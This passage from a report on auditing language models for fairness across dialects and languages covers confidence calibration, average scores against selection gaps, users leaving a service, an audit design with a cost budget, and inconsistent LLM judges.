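| Lake Geneva region | 71.3 | 25.3% |
| North-western Switzerland | 71.8 | 17.2% |
| In French | 71.4 | 25.0% |
| In German | 68.8 | 20.9% |
| In Italian | 64.1 | 18.5% |

The F1 scores for the two regions were nearly equal, but confidence was a worse guide to mistakes in the Lake Geneva region. Among the languages, confidence was the least useful for spotting mistakes in French, which had the highest F1 score, and the most useful in Italian, which had the lowest. An audit that measured only accuracy would have found only the problem in Italian.

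Methods for reducing bias often narrowed gaps in performance but widened gaps in reliability. For Chinese criminal cases grouped by region, every method narrowed the performance gap and none improved reliability. These results concern confidence in single predictions, which is different from agreement between runs, so they are only indirect evidence about erratic answers.

### Average scores and who gets selected

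When a model ranks people, the average score may not predict who benefits. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) had ten open models from 2023 and 2024 score both résumés for four jobs and essays by native and second-language writers of English. They then simulated selecting the highest-scoring candidates.

For résumés, the correlation between the average score gap and the gap in selection rates was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. Most scores were bunched near the top, but a few were extremely low. Suppose group A's résumés always score 0.98, while group B's score 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.59 the other time. Group A has the higher average (0.98 versus 0.95), but a candidate from B beats one from A nine times out of ten.

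The share of pairs in which the model preferred one group's candidate, minus the share in which it preferred the other's, predicted the selection gap better than the average score gap did. The correlation was 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays. But the average score gap also did well on essays, the task that involved non-native writers, with a correlation of 0.89.

### Users who leave

An average can also improve because dissatisfied users stop using a service. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process separately for each group:

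users next month = users this month × share who stay + new users

Suppose a service gives wrong answers 10 percent of the time to a group of 900 users and 40 percent of the time to a group of 100. Each month, each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate, while 90 people join the first group and 10 join the second. The first group stays at 900, but the second shrinks towards 25. Average accuracy rises from 87 to 89 percent, although the answers have not improved for either group.

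If the company retrains its model on the remaining users, the model may become worse for the shrinking group. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that started out equal in size, with similar accuracy. Small chance differences made one group shrink slightly. Each new model then suited the other group better, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost disappeared.

They also asked 1,000 crowdworkers to type tweets in AAE or Standard American English (SAE) with an autocomplete program and say whether they would keep using it. Simulations based on the replies suggested that training for the worst case instead of the average would raise the share of AAE users who stayed from 70 to 85 percent and slightly lower the share of SAE users who did.

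Nobody observed real users leaving, and the workers who typed AAE tweets did not necessarily speak AAE. Real users may also be more tolerant than the users in the model. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's bids to use an AI tool fell only modestly when it made many more errors. Auditors can account for users who have left by recruiting testers from the whole population, not just from current users.

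### The case for averages

Auditors need far fewer answers to estimate an average than to measure the tail, and an average also involves fewer choices. A company that measured tail quality could try several harm thresholds and publish the one that made its product look fairest.

Averages are also harder for outsiders to distort. Suppose hostile users send nonsense, and the scores of 1 percent of answers fall from 8 to 1. The overall mean falls by only 0.07, but if the mean of the worst tenth of answers was 4, it falls by at least 0.3. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that methods focused on the worst cases have this weakness, because an attacker's false data can resemble a badly served minority.

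Large gaps in the average often indicate gaps in the tail too, as they did in the 2020 study of speech recognition and in GPT-3.5's health answers in Hindi.

An auditor with a small budget should therefore start with averages. A large gap is reason enough to act. If the gap is small, a more expensive audit is worthwhile wherever a single bad answer could do serious harm.

### An audit that measures spread and tails

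A fuller audit could compare SAE writers, AAE speakers and non-native writers in these steps:

1. Set the rules in advance. Before collecting any answers, the auditors publish the measures they will use, the score that counts as harmful and the size of gap that counts as a failure.
2. Collect matched prompts. People from each group write the same 300 requests in their own words. The auditors describe each situation with pictures or in a conversation, so that nobody simply copies SAE text.
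3. Collect several wordings. Three people from each group write each request.
4. Repeat every prompt. The auditors send each one ten times with the settings that ordinary users get. They mix the groups' prompts together, so that a busy server or a change to the model affects every group.
5. Measure the baseline. The auditors calculate how much answers differ when they rerun the same SAE prompt, and how much they differ between SAE wordings.
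6. Score the answers. The judges don't know which group wrote the prompt.
7. Report each group's mean, run-to-run variability, wording variability, worst-tenth mean and share of harmful answers, all with margins of error. To calculate these margins, the auditors resample whole requests, not single answers.

Each new model needs its own audit. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* (2026) tested three leading models on legal questions worded in expert, calm everyday and distressed everyday language, and found that the effect of wording differed greatly between models. *AFL-Law* (2026) similarly checks whether models such as GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 reach the same verdict on a court case across English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish.

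Setting the rules in advance matters because there are many comparisons. Comparing each of two groups with SAE writers on five measures requires ten tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 percent level would be about 40 percent. The auditors should therefore name one main measure or require stronger evidence from each test.

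With three groups, 300 requests, three wordings and ten runs, the audit needs 27,000 answers. The table gives a rough budget based on assumed prices.

| Item | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 2,700 prompts, 5 minutes each | $25 an hour | $5,625 |
| Generating answers | 27,000 answers, 500 tokens each | $25 per million tokens | $338 |
| Scoring by LLM judges | 81,000 scores, 1,000 tokens each | $5 per million tokens | $405 |
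| Checking by people | 1,350 answers, 4 minutes each | $60 an hour | $5,400 |

The total is about $11,800, and nearly all of it pays for people's time. Doing ten runs instead of one adds only about $670 to the computing costs. A model that reasons at length before answering could cost ten times as much to run, and an AI agent could cost even more.

Even 27,000 answers are too few for some purposes. Each group gets 9,000 answers, but to only 300 requests. If half the variance lies between requests, those 9,000 answers give about as much information as 580 independent ones. The auditors would then have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1 to 3 percent, or somewhat more because the requests match across groups.

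Adding requests would improve the audit far more than adding runs, which would hardly help. With 1,500 requests, three wordings and two runs, the audit would still collect 27,000 answers, but each group's answers would be as informative as about 2,570 independent answers. But people would have to write five times as many prompts, at a cost of about $28,000.

### Identifying the groups

Companies seldom know their users' dialects or first languages. Collecting this information raises privacy concerns because it can reveal a person's ethnicity or national origin. Eloundou and colleagues used first names instead, and had a language model analyse private chats so that they could publish overall figures without reading the chats themselves. But ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15 percent of chats, and a first name is weak evidence of how someone writes.

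Using a program to guess each user's dialect from their messages would shrink the measured gap, because the program would mislabel some users. If a fifth of the people labelled as dialect speakers write standard English, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. Such programs also tend to detect people who use many dialect features and miss those who use few. Recruiting paid volunteers who describe their own language avoids both problems, and the company does not have to label its customers.

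Auditors can also search for badly served users without any group labels, as Li and colleagues did to find the worst subpopulations. Hashimoto and colleagues' training method needs only a minimum group size, because it gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss. They warn that these examples may not match any group with a history of discrimination, and consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

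### When the judge is inconsistent

People can't score 27,000 answers cheaply, so auditors are likely to use LLM judges, whose errors can make a model's answers look erratic. Suppose a model always answers correctly, but the judge wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct answers in English and 15 percent in Swahili, at random. Two correct answers to the same question would get different verdicts 4 percent of the time in English and about 26 percent of the time in Swahili. The audit would wrongly report that the model was less consistent in Swahili.

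Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 25 languages. The judges graded reference answers that were correct in every language, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all. Fu and Liu measured agreement between languages with Fleiss's kappa, the chance-corrected measure that Resck and colleagues also used. The paper reports an average of about 0.3, but its detailed results average 0.24 for right-or-wrong verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

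Kappa can make a judge look worse than it is when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 98 percent of the answers to questions about short passages. Its kappa was only 0.14, but we can calculate from these figures that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96 percent of the time. Inconsistency was more serious in mathematics, where GPT-4o rejected 15 percent of the correct solutions and gave different verdicts on the same solution in two languages about a fifth of the time.

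Agreement with English verdicts was especially poor in low-resource languages. On the maths problems, one judge's verdicts in Telugu had almost no relation to its verdicts in English. Larger judges were not reliably more consistent. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

A vote among three open judges was more consistent than the least consistent judge in eight of ten tests, but more consistent than the best judge in only two. Fu and Liu present the vote as protection against unknowingly choosing a bad judge. Asking GPT-4o to explain its scores helped somewhat, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on the questions about passages.

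This problem can also affect English-only audits. Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of stereotypes with people's and found a correlation of 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names.

Auditors can measure a judge's errors by giving it answers of known quality, including some dangerous ones, in every language or dialect and having it score each answer several times. If repeated scores for the same answer vary more in one language, auditors can estimate how much of that language's apparent instability comes from the judge. Speakers of each language or dialect should check as many of the lowest-scoring answers as the budget allows, because a few mistakes by the judge can create a tail gap. They should also check a random sample of all answers, because the judge may have scored some dangerous ones highly.
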